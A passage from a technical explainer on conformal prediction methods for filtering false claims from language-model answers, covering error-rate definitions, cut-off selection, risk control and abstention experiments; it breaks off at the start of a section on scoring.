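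The same choice affects how to read the GPT-4o-mini results. At the 95% target, 3.6% of all answers contained an unsupported claim and 9.7% were non-empty, which implies an error rate of 37% among non-empty answers. Rehman and Yeh report 28%, most likely because they averaged the rates from 100 random splits of the data, so a split with one non-empty answer counted as much as a split with ten.

Selective risk has its own drawback, which Rosenblatt describes for the version of the FDR that ignores experiments without findings. If every claim a model makes about Hungarian botanists is false, its selective risk on that topic is 100% however strict the cut-off, until the system stops answering altogether and the rate becomes undefined. The any-error rate, however, falls steadily as fewer answers get through, so a developer can meet any target for it, even with this model.

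### Measuring what is left

Chen and colleagues argue that an empty answer is a failure if the source text contained what the user asked for. They propose four measures to report alongside the any-error rate.

The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. *Non-vacuous empirical factuality* is the share of those non-empty answers that contain no false claim, which equals one minus the selective risk. In the example with 60% empty answers, the non-empty rate is 40% and the non-vacuous empirical factuality is 75%.

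The other two concern whether the answer is still useful. An answer has *sufficient correctness* if it contains enough correct information for someone to work out the right answer to the question. GPT-5 nano, a language model, judges this from the question, the answer and a reference text. If the user had asked where Varga took her doctorate, "Ilona Varga was a botanist born in Hungary" would be non-empty and free of error but would fail this test. The test is looser than requiring a match with a reference answer, and it works for open-ended requests such as biographies, which have no single right answer.

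*Conditional sufficient correctness* applies the same test only to questions whose unfiltered answer passed it, which separates failures caused by the filter from those already in the model's answers. Deleting claims can't add information, so the share of filtered answers that pass equals the share of unfiltered answers that pass multiplied by the conditional measure. If 80% of the original answers were sufficient and three-quarters of those remained sufficient after filtering, 60% of the filtered answers are sufficient. Of the 40% that fail, half were insufficient before filtering and half became insufficient because of it.

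Counting the claims that survive is more common. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes this as the usual measure for filtered answers, on the grounds that longer and more detailed answers are more helpful. But a count gives equal weight to claims that answer the question and claims that don't. Chen and colleagues' tests of sufficiency avoid this problem but depend on an AI judge. None of Chen and colleagues' four measures is guaranteed. They describe how a filter performed on test questions, and a developer can use them to choose between detectors that all meet the same error target.

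### Matching the rate to the use

Rosenblatt retells a story by the statistician John Tukey about a psychologist who has tried 250 tests. If doctors are going to use the successful ones to diagnose an illness, even one false finding is unacceptable, so the psychologist should limit the chance of any false finding. If the psychologist is only looking for personality differences between men and women, a few false findings do little harm as long as most of the others are real, so it is enough to limit the fraction of findings that are false.

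A patient may act on any line of a medical leaflet and usually can't check it, so the any-error rate is the natural choice. But publishers don't print empty leaflets, so the rate that matters to patients is the selective risk, which is the error rate among non-empty leaflets. The publisher should look at that rate, or at least divide the guaranteed rate by the share of leaflets that are non-empty.

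In a literature search, a false entry wastes only a few minutes of the researcher's time, because they will open each paper anyway. The total time wasted depends on the number of false entries across all searches, so the pooled share is a sensible measure. A missing paper may harm the researcher's work much more than a false entry, and none of the five rates reflects that.

For a long report, the any-error rate is too strict to be much use. For a report with 100 independent claims to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, each claim would have to be about 99.9% likely to be true, and few claims would meet that standard. An exceedance guarantee fits better. For example, it could require that at least nine in ten reports have no more than 5% false claims. The expected fraction of false claims is less helpful to someone reading just one report, because it may average many good reports with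 a few terrible ones.

### Harm, relevance and omissions

All five rates count a wrong birthplace and a tenfold overdose as one false claim each. A developer could instead weight the errors, with 1 for a wrong dose and 0.01 for a wrong date, and limit the average total. As Rosenblatt notes, many error rates are averages of some loss, and a different loss can be used. But someone would then have to choose the weights, and the developer set a target because that choice is difficult.

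Whether an irrelevant claim counts as an error depends on the labels. Rehman and Yeh's checker could mark a claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counted as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto's labels had no category for irrelevant claims. A true but irrelevant remark about the weather in Vienna could therefore be an error in Rehman and Yeh's study and a success in Mohri and Hashimoto's, so a 10% error rate means different things in the two studies. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can score well under the more lenient labels by making generic, noncommittal statements.

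Omissions can mislead even when every remaining claim is true. Suppose a draft leaflet recommends two tablets a day and warns against taking them with blood thinners. If the filter deletes the warning because it scored low, the leaflet has an error rate of zero by all five definitions but is more dangerous than before. Rosenblatt describes a similar problem in brain surgery, where a scan has to locate the speech regions near a tumour and missing one could leave the patient unable to speak. For such cases he suggests measuring what share of the unreported findings were real. For a claim filter, this would be the share of deleted claims that were true. This measure counts all true claims equally, so deleting the warning would raise it no more than deleting a correct birthday.

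## Choosing the cut-off by conformal prediction

A developer who has settled on the any-error rate can use split conformal prediction to find a cut-off with a proven limit by sorting one list of numbers. "Split" means that the calibration set is kept apart from any data used to build the detector. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which built on work that Gammerman, Vovk and others had begun in the late 1990s. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to the claims in a language model's answer and named the result *conformal factuality*.

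### From labelled answers to a cut-off

The developer starts with *n* calibration answers whose claims have scores and labels, and finds the highest score of any false claim in each answer. This is the answer's *safe cut-off*, because a filter set to it or higher removes all the false claims. For the Varga answer it is 0.74. If an answer has no false claims, any cut-off is safe. Rehman and Yeh give such an answer the value minus infinity, but 0 works just as well when scores run from 0 to 1.

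The developer then sorts the *n* safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This becomes the cut-off for all future answers.

Suppose nine calibration answers have the safe cut-offs 0, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88, and the developer accepts an error rate of α = 0.2. Then *k* = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth number, 0.71. The filter keeps the three claims in the Varga answer that score above 0.71: that Varga was a botanist (0.95), was born in Hungary (0.90) and took a doctorate in Vienna (0.74). The Vienna claim is false, so this answer is one of the errors that α = 0.2 allows. With α = 0.1, *k* would be 9 and the cut-off 0.88, which would remove the Vienna claim and leave the two true ones.

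### Why the error rate stays within the target

The proof compares the new answer's safe cut-off, which nobody can compute without labels, with those of the *n* calibration answers. Suppose for now that all *n* + 1 safe cut-offs are different. If the questions and their answers are exchangeable, so are the safe cut-offs, because the same fixed calculation produces each of them. The new answer's safe cut-off then has probability 1/(*n* + 1) of taking each position when all of them are ranked from lowest to highest.

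The filtered answer is free of false claims exactly when its own safe cut-off is no higher than the one the developer chose. This happens when the new answer takes one of the first *k* positions among the *n* + 1, so

P(no false claim) = *k*/(*n* + 1) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, the nine numbers divide the scale into ten intervals, and a new answer's safe cut-off has a 10% chance of falling in each, whatever the interval's width. Varga's 0.74 fell between 0.71 and 0.88. A false claim gets through when the safe cut-off falls in that interval or the one above 0.88, which together have a 20% chance. These probabilities account for the random draw of both the calibration answers and the new answer, so they apply to the procedure as a whole rather than to this particular list of nine numbers.

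The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new answer. Suppose a developer has ten calibration answers and is aiming for an error rate of 20%. If the developer picks the eighth-lowest safe cut-off, exactly two of the ten answers contain an error. But a new answer's safe cut-off has a 3/11 chance of being higher than that, so the error rate for new answers is 27%. The formula gives *k* = ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9 instead, which leaves an error in only one calibration answer and lowers the rate for new answers to 2/11, or 18%.

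Ties between safe cut-offs do no harm if the filter also removes claims whose score equals the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto keep such claims, so they had to avoid ties. Their main score, a count out of five extra answers, gives many claims the same value. They broke these ties with GPT-4's stated confidence and a tiny amount of random noise.

### How strict the cut-off can be

A procedure that deleted every claim would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters that this one isn't much stricter than it has to be. Rounding up adds less than 1 to (*n* + 1)(1 − α), and therefore

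P(no false claim) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

With 99 calibration answers and a target of 10%, the any-error rate lies between 9% and 10%.

This upper bound requires the safe cut-offs to be distinct. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that otherwise the bound rises by the probability that the new answer ties with a calibration answer. Such ties are common in claim filtering because all error-free answers share the same safe cut-off. If 78% of a model's answers are already error-free, a developer who accepts a 30% error rate will get about 22%, because the cut-off cannot go any lower to let in more errors.

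The bound also requires what Mohri and Hashimoto call nestedness, which here means that raising the cut-off never makes a safe answer unsafe. This holds for the any-error rate but not for their partial guarantee, which allows some false claims. If at least 75% of the retained claims must be true, a cut-off of 0.50 is acceptable for the Varga answer (three of four claims are true), 0.70 is not (two of three), and 0.74 is acceptable again. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore use the lowest cut-off that is acceptable along with every higher one. For this answer it is 0.74, the same as when no false claims are allowed.

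### The smallest usable calibration set

If α is below 1/(*n* + 1), the formula gives *k* = *n* + 1, a position that doesn't exist in a list of *n* numbers. The convention is then to set the cut-off to infinity, which deletes every claim in every answer. This happens with nine calibration answers and α = 0.05, since ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10. A finite cut-off requires

(*n* + 1) × 0.95 ≤ *n*,

which means *n* ≥ 19. For α = 0.01 the minimum is 99.

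A calibration set of the minimum size is still a poor choice. With 19 answers and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the highest safe cut-off in the list, so a single invented claim with a high score determines how much text every future user sees. Rehman and Yeh used only 30 calibration answers in their tests of GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At the 95% target, *k* was 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim determined the cut-off. At the 90% target, *k* was 28, only two places lower. This is probably one reason only 17% to 60% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of question, kept any claims at the 95% target.

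### An answer as a set of statements

Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that returns a list of labels, such as several kinds of animal. The list has at least a 90% chance of including the right label, and it is longer when the picture is hard to recognise. This method is hard to apply to language models, because nobody could list all the possible biographies of Ilona Varga, and a reader would have little use for such a list.

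Mohri and Hashimoto solved this by treating an ordinary text as shorthand for a set. The set that belongs to a text *y* is

E(*y*) = {all statements *y*′ that imply *y*}.

The set E(*y*) contains every text that implies *y*. If *y* is "Varga was born in Hungary", E(*y*) includes "Varga was born in Budapest", "Varga was a botanist born in Szeged" and infinitely many others. Let *y*\* stand for the truth or, in practice, for a reference text such as the Wikipedia pages about Varga. Then *y* is correct if *y*\* implies it, that is, if *y*\* is in E(*y*). A guarantee that E(*y*) contains *y*\* is therefore also a guarantee that *y* is correct, and nobody has to list the set's members.

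Deleting claims makes the set larger. To belong to the set for the original Varga answer, a statement has to imply all five claims, and the truth doesn't. Deleting the claims about Vienna and the gold medal adds statements in which Varga graduates in Budapest without a medal, including the truth. Every statement implies an empty text, so the set for an empty text contains everything, like the output of a classifier that lists every possible label. A shorter filtered answer therefore indicates more doubt, as a longer list of labels does for a classifier. The same reasoning applies to other ways of making an answer less specific, such as replacing a town of birth with a country.

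The theorem applies to the final text, so using labels for separate claims requires the assumption that merging neither adds nor drops a claim. This means the reference implies the merged text exactly when it implies every claim that went into it. Without this assumption, a labeller would have to check the merged Varga text at every possible cut-off, which could mean checking five texts with fifteen claims between them instead of five separate claims.

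The limit on errors still holds if merging breaks the assumption by losing a true claim, though the reader gets a shorter text. But if merging adds a false claim, the any-error rate can rise to α plus the share of answers in which this happens. For example, if a language model adds a false claim to 2% of the texts it merges, the any-error rate could reach 12% instead of staying within a 10% limit. Mohri and Hashimoto prompt GPT-4 to use only the claims it receives, but a prompt can't ensure that the model complies.

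### What the filter did to GPT-4's answers

The original experiment used three datasets of hand-labelled answers written by GPT-4 around the beginning of 2024. To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset at random into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, and repeated this 1,000 times. Averaged over the splits, the share of test answers without a false claim followed the target closely.

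To measure how much text filtering removes to meet the guarantee, they set the cut-off using all the answers but one, filtered the remaining one, and repeated this for every answer. The table gives approximate results for the score based on five extra answers.

| Dataset | Error-free answers before filtering | Error-free answers after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
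| Google queries | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Biographies lost the most text because GPT-4 invented the most in them. Each dataset has 50 answers, so a single answer shifts these rates by two percentage points. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error rates before filtering don't apply to current models.

At α = 0.2, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it was not just deleting difficult answers and leaving easy ones alone. For example, it cut GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore down to the claims that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. It removed several false statements about his party and historical work. In some answers, the filter deleted every claim. When this happened to the biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, the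 merged text expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to simplify *i*⁵ + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1. It wrongly simplified the middle term to *i* instead of −*i* and gave the sum as 3*i*. At α = 0.1, the filter removed the incorrect step and the final result, leaving a correct partial solution, *i* + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

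The average over 1,000 splits was close to the target, but the share of error-free test answers varied from split to split, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A developer aiming for 80% could easily have measured 71% or 89%. Mohri and Hashimoto attribute this variation to the choice of calibration set and expect it to disappear as the set grows, but that choice accounts for only about half of the variation.

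Once a developer fixes the cut-off, the any-error rate over all future answers is also fixed, but nobody knows its exact value. The theorem limits only the average of this rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) analyses how far the rate can differ from the target for a single set. This analysis requires the answers to be independent draws from one source, not just exchangeable.

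The exact distribution follows from replacing each safe cut-off with its percentile, the share of all future answers that have a lower one. If there are no ties, the percentiles of independent draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The realised share of error-free answers is the percentile of the chosen cut-off, so it behaves like the *k*-th smallest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, which has

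mean = *k*/(*n* + 1) and variance = *k*(*n* + 1 − *k*)/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)).

For *n* = 100 and α = 0.1, *k* is 91, the mean is 0.901 and the standard deviation is 0.030. The table shows how the realised error rate varies with calibration set size at this target.

| Calibration answers | Average error rate | Standard deviation | Chance of an error rate above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.7% | 5.1 points | 9% |
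| 100 | 9.9% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.9 points | below 0.01% |

Even with 100 calibration answers, about 45% of calibration sets lead to a realised error rate above the 10% target. This doesn't violate the theorem, which only bounds the average error rate across calibration sets. That average may not reassure a developer who draws one set and uses it for years, but they can improve their odds of meeting the target by calibrating to a stricter α than they need.

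Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With a 90% target, the actual success rate then usually falls between 88% and 92%. Collecting that many labelled photographs is easy, but 1,000 biographies with a dozen claims each would require checking about 12,000 claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 150 answers in total.

Measuring the error rate on a small test set adds further variation. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the success rate in a finite batch of new cases and showed that exchangeability is enough for it. For 25 calibration and 25 test answers, Angelopoulos and Bates' formula gives a standard deviation of 7.3 points at α = 0.1 and 10.8 points at α = 0.2. Mohri and Hashimoto's nine points are therefore about what the theory predicts. At these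 sizes, the choice of calibration set contributes 25/51 of the variance and the test set contributes the rest, so enlarging the calibration set alone would not have eliminated the variation.

All users get the same cut-off, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. In the example with nine calibration answers and a 20% target, if errors were independent, the chance of an error in both of the next two answers would be 4%. The actual chance is (2 × 3)/(10 × 11), or about 5.5%, because one error suggests that the cut-off may be too low, which makes another error more likely.

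### Outside the guarantee

The safe cut-off for a calibration answer depends only on its highest-scoring false claim, so the procedure sets the same cut-off whether that cut-off deletes one true claim or fifty. The theorem therefore places no lower limit on retention.

The guarantee bounds only the average error rate, not the rate for any particular kind of question. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that when a calibration set mixes several tasks or groups of users, the error rate for any one of them may be far from the target.

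Tuning a detector on the calibration questions breaks the guarantee, and even using them to choose between two finished detectors can break it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out the same problem for a developer who compares two models on the calibration data and keeps the more accurate one. Choosing the detector on a separate set of labelled answers avoids the problem but requires more labelling.

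The error rate can also exceed α by any amount if users start asking harder questions than those in the calibration set.

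## Limits on average loss and limits held with high confidence

A developer who has assigned weights to different mistakes can limit the average harm instead of the any-error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss that has an upper bound and never increases as the cut-off rises.

### Conformal risk control

Take the earlier weights, 1 for a wrong dose and 0.01 for a wrong date, and let an answer's loss be the total for the false claims it keeps, capped at 1. Deleting a claim can't increase this loss. For each possible cut-off, the developer filters the *n* calibration answers and calculates their average loss *R*. The rule is to use the lowest cut-off for which

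(*n* × *R* + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the highest loss an answer can have, here 1. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, this becomes (99*R* + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so *R* can be at most 9/99, or about 0.091. The 99 answers may therefore have a total loss of 9 between them. Eight answers with a false dose and 91 with a false date would just pass, at 8.91.

The rule uses *B*, the cap on the loss, in place of the new answer's unknown loss, so a higher cap makes the rule stricter. If *B* were 10 instead of 1, a cut-off would be accepted only if the 99 calibration answers had no loss.

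When the loss is 1 for an answer with any false claim and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the 99 answers may contain an error. The rule then picks the 90th-lowest safe cut-off, the same cut-off that split conformal prediction picks.

The proof uses the cut-off that the developer would choose if they also had labels for the new answer, which is the lowest one at which all *n* + 1 answers have an average loss of at most α. Shuffling the answers wouldn't change this cut-off, so the new answer is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, and its expected loss is at most α. Without those labels, the developer assumes that the new answer has the largest possible loss, so the cut-off they actually use is at least as high. A higher cut-off never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

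The rule isn't much stricter than it needs to be. If the scores are continuous and the unfiltered answers would clearly miss the target, the average loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 8% in the example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks tumours in medical images, limiting the average share of tumour pixels it missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

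### Losses that rise with the cut-off

The last step of the proof fails for the false-claim fraction, which can rise when the filter removes a true claim. For the Varga answer, the fraction goes from 2/5 to 1/4, then 1/3, then 0 as the cut-off rises. Selective risk can also rise when a system abstains more. If a system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, declining 10 it would have got right raises its selective risk from 10% to about 11%.

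Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for losses like these the rule can fail almost completely, with an average loss as close to *B* as one likes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) reworks the example behind this result to show that how badly the rule fails depends on how many cut-offs the developer tries. Suppose the highest cut-off removes everything, while each lower one is bad, leaving an error in a fifth of answers, with errors independent across cut-offs. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, a bad cut-off passes if at most nine answers contain an error, which has a probability of about 0.27%. With 100 bad cut-offs, the average loss is 4.7%, because usually none of them passes and the rule removes everything. With 1,000, at least one almost always passes by luck, and the average loss is 18.6%.

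Real filters are less erratic, since neighbouring cut-offs keep nearly the same claims. But the example shows why it isn't safe to take the most lenient cut-off that looks good on the calibration set.

One repair replaces the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any higher one. Varga's sequence becomes 2/5, 1/3, 1/3, 0, which never rises, so the original proof applies again. Mohri and Hashimoto's partial guarantee relies on the same repair. The repair works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

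For selective risk this repair is useless. Selective risk is at most α when

P(answered and wrong) − α × P(answered) ≤ 0,

so each wrong answer costs 1 − α, each right answer earns α, and declining counts as zero. With α = 0.1, nine right answers pay for one wrong one, the same exchange rate as in Kalai and colleagues' proposed tests at a confidence target of 0.9. But every right answer loses its credit at some higher cut-off, where the system declines the question. The worst-case loss of a right answer is therefore zero, nothing can pay for even one error, and the rule declines everything.

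Another approach is to accept a small excess and aim lower. Aldirawi and colleagues proved that with *m* cut-offs, independent calibration answers and a strictest cut-off that meets the target, the average loss exceeds α by at most

*B* × √(log(2*m*)/(2*n*)) + *B*/(2√(2*n* log(2*m*))).

For 100 cut-offs and *B* = 1, this is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration answers and 0.018 with 10,000. A developer who wants a 10% limit with 1,000 calibration answers would have to calibrate to about 4.4%. They also proved that this rule's worst-case excess cannot shrink faster than √(log *m*/*n*).

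The worst case may be far from typical, however. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bounds the excess by how much the chosen cut-off depends on any single calibration example. For selective risk, let *K* be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the cut-off moves when one example is left out. The excess in the average loss is then at most

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*]/(*n* + 1).

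If *K* averages 3, with α = 0.1 and 999 calibration examples, β is 0.0054. *K* tends to be small when the detector ranks well, because the error rate then crosses the target once and moves away from it. *K* can be large when the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking.

Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 on a photograph-recognition test with 1,000 calibration images, where the unadjusted rule fell just short of its 90% accuracy target. For the share of falsely marked pixels in tumour images, which resembles the false-claim fraction, the estimate was only 0.00007. Both estimates come from resampling the calibration data, and no theorem yet guarantees that they are high enough.

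The limit on selective risk is also looser for systems that answer rarely. Angelopoulos states the limit as α + β, but Wang and colleagues show that β, the excess in the average loss, has to be divided by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 10%, a β of 0.006 allows a selective risk six percentage points above the target.

### Confidence in one calibration set

All the limits so far hold on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a higher error rate. To guard against this, the developer can choose a second number, δ, and require that, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen cut-off has an error rate of at most α.

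For a single cut-off fixed in advance, a high-confidence limit can be calculated from the binomial distribution alone. Suppose the system answers 59 of the calibration questions and gets them all right. If its true selective risk were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With no errors, 59 is the minimum number of accepted answers needed to certify a selective risk below 5% with 95% confidence. The table shows how many accepted answers the developer needs if some are wrong.

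| Errors among accepted answers | Needed to certify 5% | Needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Split conformal prediction needs only 19 labelled answers for a 5% error target and 99 for a 1% target, because it limits just the average error rate. With 19 answers and a 5% target, the realised error rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%.

These are counts of accepted answers. A system that answers a fifth of questions needs about 295 labelled questions to collect 59 of them.

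### Choosing among many cut-offs

The binomial calculation isn't valid for a cut-off that the developer picked because it did well. If each of 100 slightly unsafe cut-offs has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be far above 5%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of cut-off as a multiple-testing problem. The developer lists the candidate cut-offs in advance and, for each, tests the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. Each test gives a p-value, and a correction keeps the probability of approving any unsafe cut-off below δ, as *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes. The developer can then use whichever approved cut-off keeps the most text. The argument does not require the loss to fall as the cut-off rises.

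The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidate cut-offs. For 100 cut-offs and δ = 0.05, each test must pass at the 0.0005 level, which takes 149 accepted answers without an error instead of 59.

Another correction lets the developer run each test at the full level δ. The developer tests the cut-offs in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe cut-off can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. But if the first cut-off is very strict, it may accept only 20 calibration answers, too few to certify a 5% error rate, and the procedure would stop without approving anything.

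Losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the false-claim fraction, need a more general test than the binomial one. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives a p-value of exp(−2*n*(α − *R*)²) when the calibration average *R* is below α. If 400 answers average 0.05 and the target is 0.1, the p-value is 0.135, which is above 0.05, so the cut-off fails at 95% confidence. If each loss were either 0 or 1, with 20 errors in 400 answers, the binomial p-value would be about 0.0002.

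*IntroConformal*, the method for models that describe images, combines this inequality with a correction for up to 20,000 cut-offs. With 400 calibration prompts, cut-offs that each pass at a level of 0.1 jointly satisfy only a looser limit of 0.170.

### Does searching reduce the number of tests?

To get their guarantee, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) choose a confidence cut-off by binary search. They sort *m* labelled examples by the model's confidence and calculate the binomial limit for the cut-off at the middle of the list. If the limit is below the target, they try a more lenient cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps (log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3, rounded up), so they test each cut-off at δ/13 instead of δ/5,000.

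On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network got 6.5% of all images wrong. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, it still answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error stayed below the certified limit at all six targets they tried.

Dividing δ by 13 may not be enough, because the proof treats the cut-off at each step as if it had been fixed before anyone saw the labels. From the second step on, the search's path depends on the labels, and it could end at any of about 5,000 cut-offs. By chance, the labels may both lead the search to a cut-off and make that cut-off look safe.

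Thirteen tests do suffice if the candidate cut-offs are fixed in advance and the true selective risk never falls as the cut-off becomes more lenient. If every test were correct, the search would follow a path of at most 13 cut-offs that doesn't depend on the labels. If a safe cut-off on this path fails its test, the search moves to stricter ones, which are all safe too. So the search can approve an unsafe cut-off only by wrongly approving one on this path, and the probability of that is at most δ.

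But true selective risk can fall when a detector scores a group of right answers below a group of wrong ones. For this reason, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may not find a cut-off that meets the target. Six successful tests can't settle this, because all six would probably succeed even if the failure rate were several times higher than 0.1%.

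Extra caution requires fairly few additional examples. If none of the accepted examples are errors, the developer needs 469 of them to certify a 2% limit at δ = 0.001 with a correction for 13 tests, and 764 with a correction for all 5,000 possible cut-offs.

### Declining whole questions

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to a model that either answers a question or declines to answer. They took the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more with some randomness, and asked the same model whether each of the ten agreed with the first. The prompt included the question because it can affect whether two answers are equivalent. The score is the number of matches. A version that uses less compute gets the count from a single prompt, averaging the possible counts weighted by the probabilities the model gives them.

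The loss is 1 if the system answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. Declining more questions never increases this loss, so the original rule works unchanged. But the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including declined ones, and does not limit selective risk.

The table shows results for an early version of Google's Gemini Pro with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 and 800 questions. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. The last column is the average error rate divided by the average answer rate.

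| Questions and target | Score | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | averaged match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | probability of the answer text | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | match count | 100% | 0% | – |
| TriviaQA, 10% | averaged match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
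| TriviaQA, 10% | probability of the answer text | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

With the averaged match count, the system met its 10% target on TriviaQA, although a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong. With the plain match count, it declined every question there, evidently because too many wrong answers had the support of all ten samples for any less strict cut-off to meet the target. The probability of the answer text did much worse than matching on the puzzles, where answers are often long and their probability depends heavily on length, but it was competitive on trivia.

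The labels in this experiment were also uncertain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues asked the model to judge whether a long answer to a puzzle was right by comparing it with the reference answer. Based on their calibration of this check, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, when the target was 5%.

They also tried several limits that hold with 95% confidence. With large calibration sets, the best of these made the model decline about as many questions as the rule for averages did. Their results for very small sets are hard to trust. With ten calibration questions and a 10% target, the model answered more than 99% of the puzzles under one supposedly high-confidence method and got about 12% wrong. Ten questions are too few to establish a 10% limit with 95% confidence, even if the model gets them all right, because a model with a 10% error rate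 would do so 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A correct version of the method would therefore have made the model decline every puzzle.

### Limits on the answers actually given

Later work on question answering mostly targets selective risk. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) calculate a binomial upper limit on this risk at every cut-off and use the most lenient cut-off whose limit is below the target. In tests with five language models, this kept more correct answers than an earlier method that controls the false discovery rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar rule.

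Both rules need more than a separate 95% limit for each cut-off. Even if the true risk rises steadily as the cut-off becomes more lenient, many cut-offs may be unsafe, and if any of them passes by chance, the most lenient cut-off to pass will be unsafe. Stopping at the first failure, or correcting for the number of cut-offs, would fix this problem.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues gave an exact example of this kind of problem, using independent data. In it, an earlier rule for selective risk exceeds its target because it scans all the cut-offs and takes the most lenient one that looks acceptable. Their replacement starts from a cut-off known to be safe, the *anchor*, and uses the calibration data to loosen it only slightly. The amount of loosening depends on the anchor's margin, which is its answer rate multiplied by the gap between the target and the anchor's selective risk.

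For example, an anchor that answers 40% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong has a margin of 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.02 against a 10% target. Wang and colleagues derive two certificates. With 999 calibration questions, the less conservative one allows the cut-off to move past at most 20 more of them, which raises the answer rate by up to about two percentage points. They found useful gains on three question sets, but the cut-off could move little when the margin was small. A separate set of labelled questions can certify the margin with probability 1 − δ, but the final limit on selective risk still holds only on average over the calibration sets used to loosen the anchor.

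A system can satisfy all of these limits by declining almost every question. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a minimum answer rate, and its procedure either certifies both the error limit and the answer rate or reports that it can't. Checking the answer rate requires only unlabelled questions.

If no cut-off meets both requirements, the developer needs a better model or a better detector. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared a calibrated confidence filter with a separately trained selector that decides whether to show the model's answer. On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers on average and had a lower selective risk, but the experiments did not establish that these gains carry over reliably to other datasets.

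## How scores and truth labels decide how much of an answer survives

Calibration limits the error rate even when the scores are useless, so a better detector helps by letting more of each answer survive.

If claims are scored at random, the guarantee still holds, but few claims survive. Suppose every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and each claim's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An answer's safe cut-off is the higher of its two false claims' scores, which is below *t* with probability *t*². For an any-error rate of 10%, a large calibration set therefore gives a cut-off of √0.9, or about 0.949. The filter then deletes 95% of the true claims and leaves 59% of the answers empty. About a quarter of the non-empty answers (0.10/0.41) contain a false claim.

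### One false claim can set the cut-off

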